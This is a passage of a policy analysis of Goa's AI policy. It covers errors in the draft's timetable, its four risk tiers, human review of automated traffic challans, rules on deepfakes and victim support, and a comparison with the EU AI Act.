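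The editorial's call for regular audits is partly redundant because the draft already requires yearly outside audits of high-risk systems. The draft's other safeguards include rules on deepfakes.

Separately, Goa's IT department has prepared a report proposing to restrict children under 16 from using harmful social media platforms. Khaunte said in April that the state would submit it to the national IT minister and seek changes to national law. Press coverage up to early December reports no decision, and Goa has not announced its own restriction.

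### Errors in the timetable

The draft was to apply for three years from the date the government notified it, but several of its dates don't fit that period or contradict each other.

| Item | Dates in the draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Second phase of the policy | January 2026 to March 2027 | It starts before the first phase, which begins in April 2026 |
| Toolkit for buying AI | 2027 in three places and 2029 in another | Departments cannot tell when they will have it |
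| 50,000 certified people | 2030 | The policy ends in 2029 |
| Outside evaluation of the main programmes | Years 2 and 4 | There is no Year 4 |
| Review of the policy | 2028 and 2029 in one clause, 2028 and 2030 in another | The 2030 review would come after the policy ends |

The first error is probably a typo for January 2027. Most of the others seem to be left over from an earlier, longer plan. The draft describes the 2028 deadline for the Centres of Excellence as "accelerated from 2030" and gives the centres five years of funding, which would last until about 2033 if they opened in 2028.

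The toolkit's release date matters most because the toolkit is to contain standard contract terms for AI purchases and a checklist for every new government system from 2027 onwards. If it came out in 2029, departments would buy AI for two years without the terms meant to protect the public.

The final version did not fix the certification date. According to Business Standard, the target is still 2030, while the outlay covers three financial years ending in March 2029. The state could reasonably set a goal for after the policy ends, but it has not announced who will pay for the last year of training. The newspaper's report does not cover the other four errors, so it is unclear whether officials corrected them.

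Officials had to change at least one other date. Under the draft, the process for assessing risky AI systems was due to be working by September 2026, a month before the final policy came out. A State AI Action Plan with detailed targets for each programme is due within six months of notification, which means by 22 April 2027 if the government notified the policy on the day it unveiled it.

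## Goa's four risk tiers and its rules on deepfakes

Goa's draft policy requires state bodies to sort every AI system they buy, build or use into one of four tiers by how much harm it could do. Maharashtra's policy, as reported, includes a check of how ready each department is but no such test for individual systems.

Goa may not have kept these rules in its final policy. Business Standard's account of that policy covers money, training and small firms, but doesn't mention risk tiers or deepfakes. NDTV's *In Final Stage, Under Review*, published while departments were still reviewing the policy, listed guidelines on responsible AI, privacy and ethical deployment among the policy's contents. Goa therefore probably kept some rules of this kind, but no published account confirms that it kept the tiers, the conditions for high-risk systems or the chapter on deepfakes.

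### The tiers

| Tier | Systems it covers | Examples in the draft | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Systems the state will not buy, use or allow in public functions it controls | Social scoring of citizens, untargeted mass collection of biometric data, emotion recognition for routine monitoring at school or work, fake intimate images | Banned |
| High-risk | Systems that materially influence decisions about people's rights, entitlements, health, safety or legal standing | Hospital triage, student assessment, scoring for benefits, police tools | Four conditions before use, then yearly outside audits |
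| Medium-risk | Systems that improve operations but could affect safety or rights | Tourist crowd management, traffic routing that affects ambulances, checks of building plans | None specific to the tier |
| Low-risk | Internal systems with no direct effect on citizens | Productivity and analytics software | Data protection and cybersecurity rules |

A system's risk tier depends on what it does, not on the technology it uses. For example, a language model is low-risk when it summarises minutes for officials but high-risk when it scores pension applications.

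The line between high and medium risk matters most because the draft attaches no specific conditions to the medium tier. This gives a department in a hurry a good reason to call its system medium-risk. The draft's examples don't always make the line clear. It puts checks of building plans in the medium tier, but software that leads an official to reject a family's plans for a house affects the family's legal rights, which sounds high-risk.

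The high-risk tier also includes generative AI in public-facing services if it can produce "synthetic media". Elsewhere the draft counts text as synthetic media, so the chatbot planned for the state's GoaOnline portal seems to be high-risk.

### What a high-risk system needs before use

A department may not put a high-risk system into service until it has met four conditions:

1. It has an approved AI Impact Assessment (AIIA), a written account of the risks and of how the department will reduce them.
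2. It has a Human Oversight Plan.
3. It has filed documentation of the model and its datasets with the IT department.
4. The system's cybersecurity and logging controls meet the State AI Assurance Standard.

Suppose a public hospital wants software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The assessment should cover what happens if the software puts someone with a heart attack at the back of the queue. The oversight plan should name the nurse who can overrule the software. The documentation should show whether the training data included patients like those in Goa, and the logs should let an investigator find out why a patient waited four hours.

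The draft does not specify who approves an assessment, so a department might approve its own. It mentions the State AI Assurance Standard once, without explaining it. It sets no deadline for assessing systems already in use, although it sets a target of December 2027 for departments to classify every government system.

Departments also don't have to publish their assessments. The state would publish a yearly report with a summary of its risk register, but a patient who wants to read the hospital's assessment would probably have to file a request under the Right to Information Act.

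### The Goa AI Authority

The Goa AI Authority is the obvious body to approve assessments. Under the draft, it would publish the Risk Classification Schedule, an official list that assigns particular uses of AI to tiers. It would also keep a register of assessments for systems that can produce deepfakes, and report every year on the harm deepfakes cause. The draft's list of budget items includes the Authority's staff.

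But the chapter on institutions leaves out the authority, though it describes the advisory council, the IT department, a non-profit company, a chief data officer, an AI officer in each department and the state police's cyber cell. As a result, the draft does not establish who would lead the authority, who would appoint its members or whether it could stop a department from using a dangerous system. The timetable specifies only that the government would create it by executive order in 2026. Press coverage up to early December reports no such order.

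Because of this omission, one clause makes the authority responsible for maintaining a public list of deepfake detection tools, while another gives the same job to the IT department. If the government resolves such overlaps by putting the authority inside that department, officials who promote AI will also judge its risks.

The classification schedule and the assessment process were due to be working by September 2026, before the final policy existed. The schedule needs 45 to 60 days of public consultation, so if the government had not started consulting by 5 December, it could not finish the schedule before the middle of January 2027. Until the schedule is finished, each department would have to classify its own systems using little more than the examples in the table.

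### Enforcement through purchasing

Goa plans to enforce these rules mainly through contracts. Info Tech Corporation of Goa (ITG), the state's IT purchasing company, would put standard clauses into every tender and into its agreements with pre-approved suppliers. The clauses would cover risk classification, impact assessments, model documentation, the state's right to audit the system and the supplier's duty to report incidents. If a supplier broke them, the state could withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future work.

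This is a sensible method for a state government because it needs no new law. Suppose a company sells a hospital a Rs 1 crore system and the last Rs 20 lakh is due after testing. If the company refuses to hand over its error rates, the state can withhold the Rs 20 lakh, and the company will have trouble objecting because it signed the contract.

Any AI purchase above Rs 10 lakh (about $10,800) would also need a Technical Assessment Memorandum. The draft does not list what officials must put in it.

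The draft's penalties apply only to suppliers, not to departments or officials, which is a serious weakness. If a hospital's managers ignore their own oversight plan and let the software decide alone, ending the supplier's contract punishes the supplier for the managers' failure.

Some systems will also fall outside the tender clauses. A department can use a free chatbot, or software from the National Informatics Centre, without holding a tender. Contracts signed before the policy will not contain the clauses either, and the state can add them only if the supplier agrees.

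Info Tech Corporation of Goa (ITG) is also an awkward choice of enforcer because it helps to buy surveillance systems. It says it worked with Goa Police to appoint the company that built the state's vehicle-monitoring system. Someone outside ITG should check whether such contracts meet the conditions.

### Whom the rules reach

The draft requires only government departments and other state bodies to classify AI systems, and it defines an impact assessment as something a state body must complete. It therefore places no duty on most of the private systems it claims to cover, which include systems in Goa and some outside it.

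| System | Do the rules reach it? | How Goa could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software in a government hospital | Yes | Contract with the supplier |
| A tourism app built with a state grant | Yes, for the funded work | Conditions of the grant |
| A company that wants the tax refund for research centres | Yes, if it applies | Refusal of the refund |
| Diagnostic software in a private hospital | Only on paper | Nothing in the draft |
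| A foreign website that uses AI to set Goan hotel prices | Only on paper | Nothing in the draft |

A public hospital and a private one could therefore use identical software under different rules. Only the public hospital's patients would have the benefit of an impact assessment and a yearly audit, unless some other law required them at the private one. Goa could close part of this gap through its licensing rules for hospitals, but an AI policy cannot change those rules.

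### Beach cameras and dropout prediction

The simplest way to classify a difficult case is to start with the strictest tier and work down.

Goa wants cameras on busy beaches that can detect swimmers in distress, rip currents, unattended luggage and public disorder, and automatically alert lifeguards or emergency services. The cameras are not prohibited as long as they don't collect people's biometric data, and they can spot a drowning swimmer without identifying them. But distress detection belongs in the high-risk tier because an alert affects a lifeguard's decision about someone's safety. Alerts about disorder belong there too if they go to the police. The draft lists counting people to predict crowds as an example of medium risk.

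One camera could therefore fall into two tiers, and the department should apply the stricter rules to the whole system. The draft already requires a Human Oversight Plan for all beach surveillance, but the impact assessment would still be important because the main danger is that lifeguards rely on the cameras and watch the water less closely. A system that missed one swimmer in 20 could then make a beach more dangerous than it was before.

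The second case is software that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. It would be prohibited if it read children's emotions from their faces. The draft's education section bans emotion recognition in schools outright, while the list of prohibited systems bans it only for "routine monitoring". Schools should follow the stricter version.

A prediction about a pupil based on attendance and marks is allowed but probably high-risk, since it is a form of student assessment and influences what the school does next. A mistake does little harm if the flagged pupil gets free tutoring, but if teachers give up on her or steer her away from science, the prediction could help cause the outcome it predicts. A forecast of how many pupils will leave each district, used only to plan teacher numbers, would be medium- or low-risk because it does not single out any child.

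The draft also excludes face-recognition attendance from Goa's schools and cites the risk tiers as the reason, but the tiers don't mention it. The ban is in an annex about Andhra Pradesh, where a headteacher is unlikely to look for it, so it would be safer to add face-recognition attendance to the prohibited list.

### The automated traffic fines

Goa began full enforcement with AI traffic cameras at 26 locations on 1 August 2026, 82 days before it unveiled the final policy. The cameras detect offences such as speeding, riding without a helmet and using a phone while driving, and the vehicle's owner gets an electronic *challan*, or penalty notice. The Goan's *Smart challans coming; 9 road violations to be auto-detected in Phase-1* (2026) lists fines from Rs 1,000 for riding without a helmet to Rs 10,000 for not giving way to an ambulance. The system also looks up the vehicle in VAHAN, the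 national registration database, and can add a penalty for expired insurance to the same challan.

This system is high-risk under the draft, which lists "AI-assisted law enforcement tools" as an example of high-risk AI. An annex also requires a Human Oversight Plan and a complaints process for automated traffic enforcement. The cameras are also used to adjust traffic lights to the length of the queue, and that use is at most medium-risk.

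Whatever the tier, the draft also says AI may not be "the sole basis for any adverse administrative decision", and a human must review and explain the decision. A challan could count as such a decision, though officials could reply that it is only an accusation because the owner has 45 days to contest it. Under the national rules for 2026, an owner who does not respond in that time accepts the challan by default and must pay within 30 days, according to Zee Business. Until the owner pays, the transport department will not process services such as a transfer of ownership. Five challans in a year mean automatic disqualification from driving, according to Onmanorama's *Repeat traffic violators risk losing licence under new motor vehicle rules* (2026).

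A motorist who misses a text message could therefore receive a final penalty without a person reviewing the case. That would break the draft's rule, which requires human review even if the motorist doesn't request it.

National law is less strict. Mumbai Live reports that the rules allow electronic systems to generate challans automatically. Each challan needs clear photographic evidence and the number plate, date, time and place, according to The Hans India's *Govt issues notification on electronic monitoring, road safety*. Rule 167A in Commercial Law Publishers' *The Central Motor Vehicles Rules, 1989* also requires the device to have a certificate of accuracy that the state renews every year.

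### Whether an officer reviews each fine

According to *Launch of Intelligent Traffic Management System (ITMS) at Goa* (2024), an earlier version of Goa's traffic camera system required a police or transport officer to confirm each violation. The vehicle's owner then had seven days to respond to a notice before the system issued a challan.

Accounts of the 2026 system don't mention that step. Transport officials told The Goan in July that the system would generate the challan immediately after detecting a violation. A week later, The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance flags 35K violations in 48 hours* (2026) reported that the system processes violations automatically and sends challans directly to owners' phones. Prudent Media's *AI Traffic Cameras Go Live in Goa from Tomorrow* doesn't mention a role for officers either, and reports that the cameras remove the need for manual enforcement "in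 many cases".

However, someone or something discards most detections. On 15 July the cameras recorded around 23,255 violations, but only 17 motorists got challans, or about one for every 1,370 violations. The Transport Department had chosen a gentle start, so an officer may have picked the clearest cases, or a software setting may have filtered out the rest.

The August violation figures almost certainly count challans (traffic tickets), not everything the cameras detected. The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance sees gradual rise in challans, violations below trial-phase levels* (2026) gives 23 violations on the first day of full enforcement, 116 on the second and 224 on the third, compared with nearly 52,000 on one day in June. Officials credited better driving. But in The Goan's *Beware! AI-enabled traffic challans go live from today* (2026), an official put the improvement since June at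 nearly 80 per cent, which would still leave about 10,000 violations a day.

If so, the state is still ignoring most violations, and drivers cannot know how it chooses which ones to act on. The Transport Department could settle the question by publishing the number of detections, how many an officer reviewed and how many led to a fine.

Reviewing every challan would be feasible at the August level. At two minutes each, 224 challans would take one officer about seven and a half hours. Reviewing all 23,255 detections from 15 July would take 97 officers one eight-hour day. The workload will rise as enforcement becomes stricter. The Goan's *AI camera rollout still on 'trial'* (2026) reports that the transport minister, Mauvin Godinho, plans to add 29 locations by next year. He called the current enforcement "a sort of trial", so this is a good time to add the review.

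In April, the police cited human review to defend other fines. They said they did not need Rule 167A certificates for equipment such as speed guns and breath testers because officers verified the data and issued every challan manually, according to The Goan's *Traffic cops deny illegality in Rs 3 crore fine collection* (2026). That defence would not work for cameras that issue challans automatically. If no officer checks the new fines, the cameras need valid certificates under national law, and the lack of review conflicts with the draft.

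### What a reviewer would need to check

A quick look at a photograph would catch some mistakes, such as a turban or dark helmet misclassified by the camera as a bare head, but not errors in the databases, which have caused much of the trouble so far.

The Goan (2026) reported that, during testing, the system penalised new vehicles for lacking pollution certificates not required in their first year. Officials temporarily suspended a related AI system at the Polem checkpost on Goa's southern border after repeated errors led to congestion and protests. In The Navhind Times' *AI vehicle checking system faces flak over challan errors*, an official explained that some other states' pollution records were not connected to VAHAN, and officials were cancelling the incorrect challans.

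Carlos Alvares Ferreira, an opposition legislator, raised a worse case. According to Herald Goa, a man on a two-wheeler received a Rs 13,000 challan, based on CCTV footage, for allegedly failing to stop for police, although no police had stopped him. Officials told Ferreira that a software update had not gone through and that the system had then generated inaccurate fines.

A single database error can also lead to repeated challans. A commuter whose valid insurance is missing from VAHAN could pass the same camera every morning and collect five challans in a week, enough to put his licence at risk. An impact assessment should identify this problem before the system goes live. One solution would be to stop issuing challans for a missing document once the owner has disputed the first, and have an officer check the original record.

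### The deepfake rules for government

The draft's longest chapter on a single risk is about deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered video, audio, images or text that misrepresents a real person or event. Deepfakes are a particular concern for Goa because a fake video of a crime on a beach could frighten tourists away, and fake intimate images could harm residents and visitors.

The firmest rules apply to the government. State bodies and their contractors may not invent statements by a real person without that person's informed consent, or use Goans' faces to train generative AI without explicit consent. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI at the start of every conversation. Official press releases, videos and announcements made or edited with generative AI must carry a visible label and, where technically possible, a provenance mark.

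The draft recommends the C2PA standard for these marks. The software that creates a video attaches a cryptographically signed record of where the video came from and how it was edited. If someone later changes the video, the signature no longer matches. But many websites remove these records on upload, and screen recordings don't include them, so a missing mark doesn't mean that a video is fake.

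The draft also requires marks on the wrong videos, because it covers only content made with generative AI. A genuine speech by the chief minister, filmed with an ordinary camera, would have no mark, and neither would a convincing fake if its maker left the mark off. If the state marked all its official videos, journalists could at least confirm the real ones.

The police cyber cell would get a deepfake detection tool by 2027. The draft classifies such tools as high-risk when police use them to judge evidence. That classification is right because a wrong result could lead police to dismiss a real recording of a crime or treat a fake as proof of one.

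### Help for victims and the national takedown rules

A Deepfake Victim Support Desk in the cyber cell would acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours, send a takedown request to the platform within 48 hours and update the victim within seven days. Women officers would be available for cases involving intimate images. Victims would get legal aid and would not have to reveal their identity publicly to get help.

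The desk is due in 2027, as is a faster procedure for intimate images, election deepfakes and impersonation of state officials. Both could easily come too late for the state election early that year. The procedure would give the cyber cell a 24-hour route to platforms' safety teams. The draft gives the election work to the State Election Commission, but in India state commissions run local elections, and the national Election Commission runs those for state legislatures. Another clause mentions coordination with the national body.

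The draft wrongly dates two national rules, the duty to label AI-made content and the three-hour takedown limit, to November 2025. The national IT ministry notified both on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The amendment that took effect in November 2025 dealt with which officials can order a takedown. The draft also dates the national AI guidelines of November 2025 to February 2026, so someone may have swapped the two dates.

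The draft also refers to "Significant Grievance Indicator provisions", which don't exist. In discussions of the rules, SGI stands for "synthetically generated information". The three-hour limit applies to online platforms of any size after an order from a court or an authorised government officer, though the draft describes it as a duty of large social media companies.

The most harmful omission is the separate rule for intimate images, which requires a platform to act within two hours of a complaint from the person in the image or someone complaining on their behalf. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude image of herself at 9 am on Monday. Under the draft, the support desk could wait until 9 am on Wednesday to send its request. If she complained to the platform herself at once, it would have to act by 11 am that day.

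The desk could therefore help most by filing that complaint with her while she is still on the phone. The 48-hour limit is far too long for intimate images, though it may make sense for complicated fraud cases.

Goa has little power to impose its own duties on platforms. The draft recognises that regulating them is up to the national government, yet it also proposes a state directive with "specific obligations" for platforms operating in Goa. The parts addressed to departments and suppliers could work, but a social media company could treat the rest as voluntary.

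National law may soon change again. Odisha Diary's *Government Strengthens Framework to Counter AI-Generated Deepfakes through Legal Safeguards* (2026) reports that in July the national government listed existing laws and rules on deepfakes. In October the national IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and said deepfakes would be a major focus (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)).

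### Comparison with the EU's AI Act

Goa's tiers closely resemble those of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Both ban social scoring and restrict emotion recognition at work and in schools. They also treat benefits decisions, student assessment and many police tools as high-risk, and require documentation, logging and human oversight for such systems.

Goa's policy differs from the EU Act mainly in legal force. The EU Act binds private companies as well as governments, and the maximum fine for a prohibited use is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Goa's strongest penalty is to stop doing business with a supplier.

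The EU's middle tier covers systems, including chatbots and deepfake generators, whose makers or users must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Goa applies similar disclosure rules to the government, but its medium tier covers operational systems such as crowd management. Goa's high-risk tier may be broader than the EU's in one respect, since it includes traffic fines. The EU's category for police tools concerns criminal offences, and many European countries treat minor traffic violations as administrative offences.

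Besides borrowing ideas, the draft would have Goa's procurement framework monitor compliance "with the GDPR and AI Act". The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and it does not normally apply to a Goan department, even one whose cameras record European tourists in Goa. It can apply to a Goan hotel that markets rooms to people in Europe. Elsewhere the draft correctly treats India's data protection Act as the legal minimum, so this clause may have come from a European template.

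If the mistake were repeated in the tenders, a small company in Panaji bidding to build a bus timetable app might have to pay a lawyer to show that it complied with two European laws that do not apply to the app. Large suppliers that already sell in Europe could meet the requirement easily, which would give them an advantage over small local firms.
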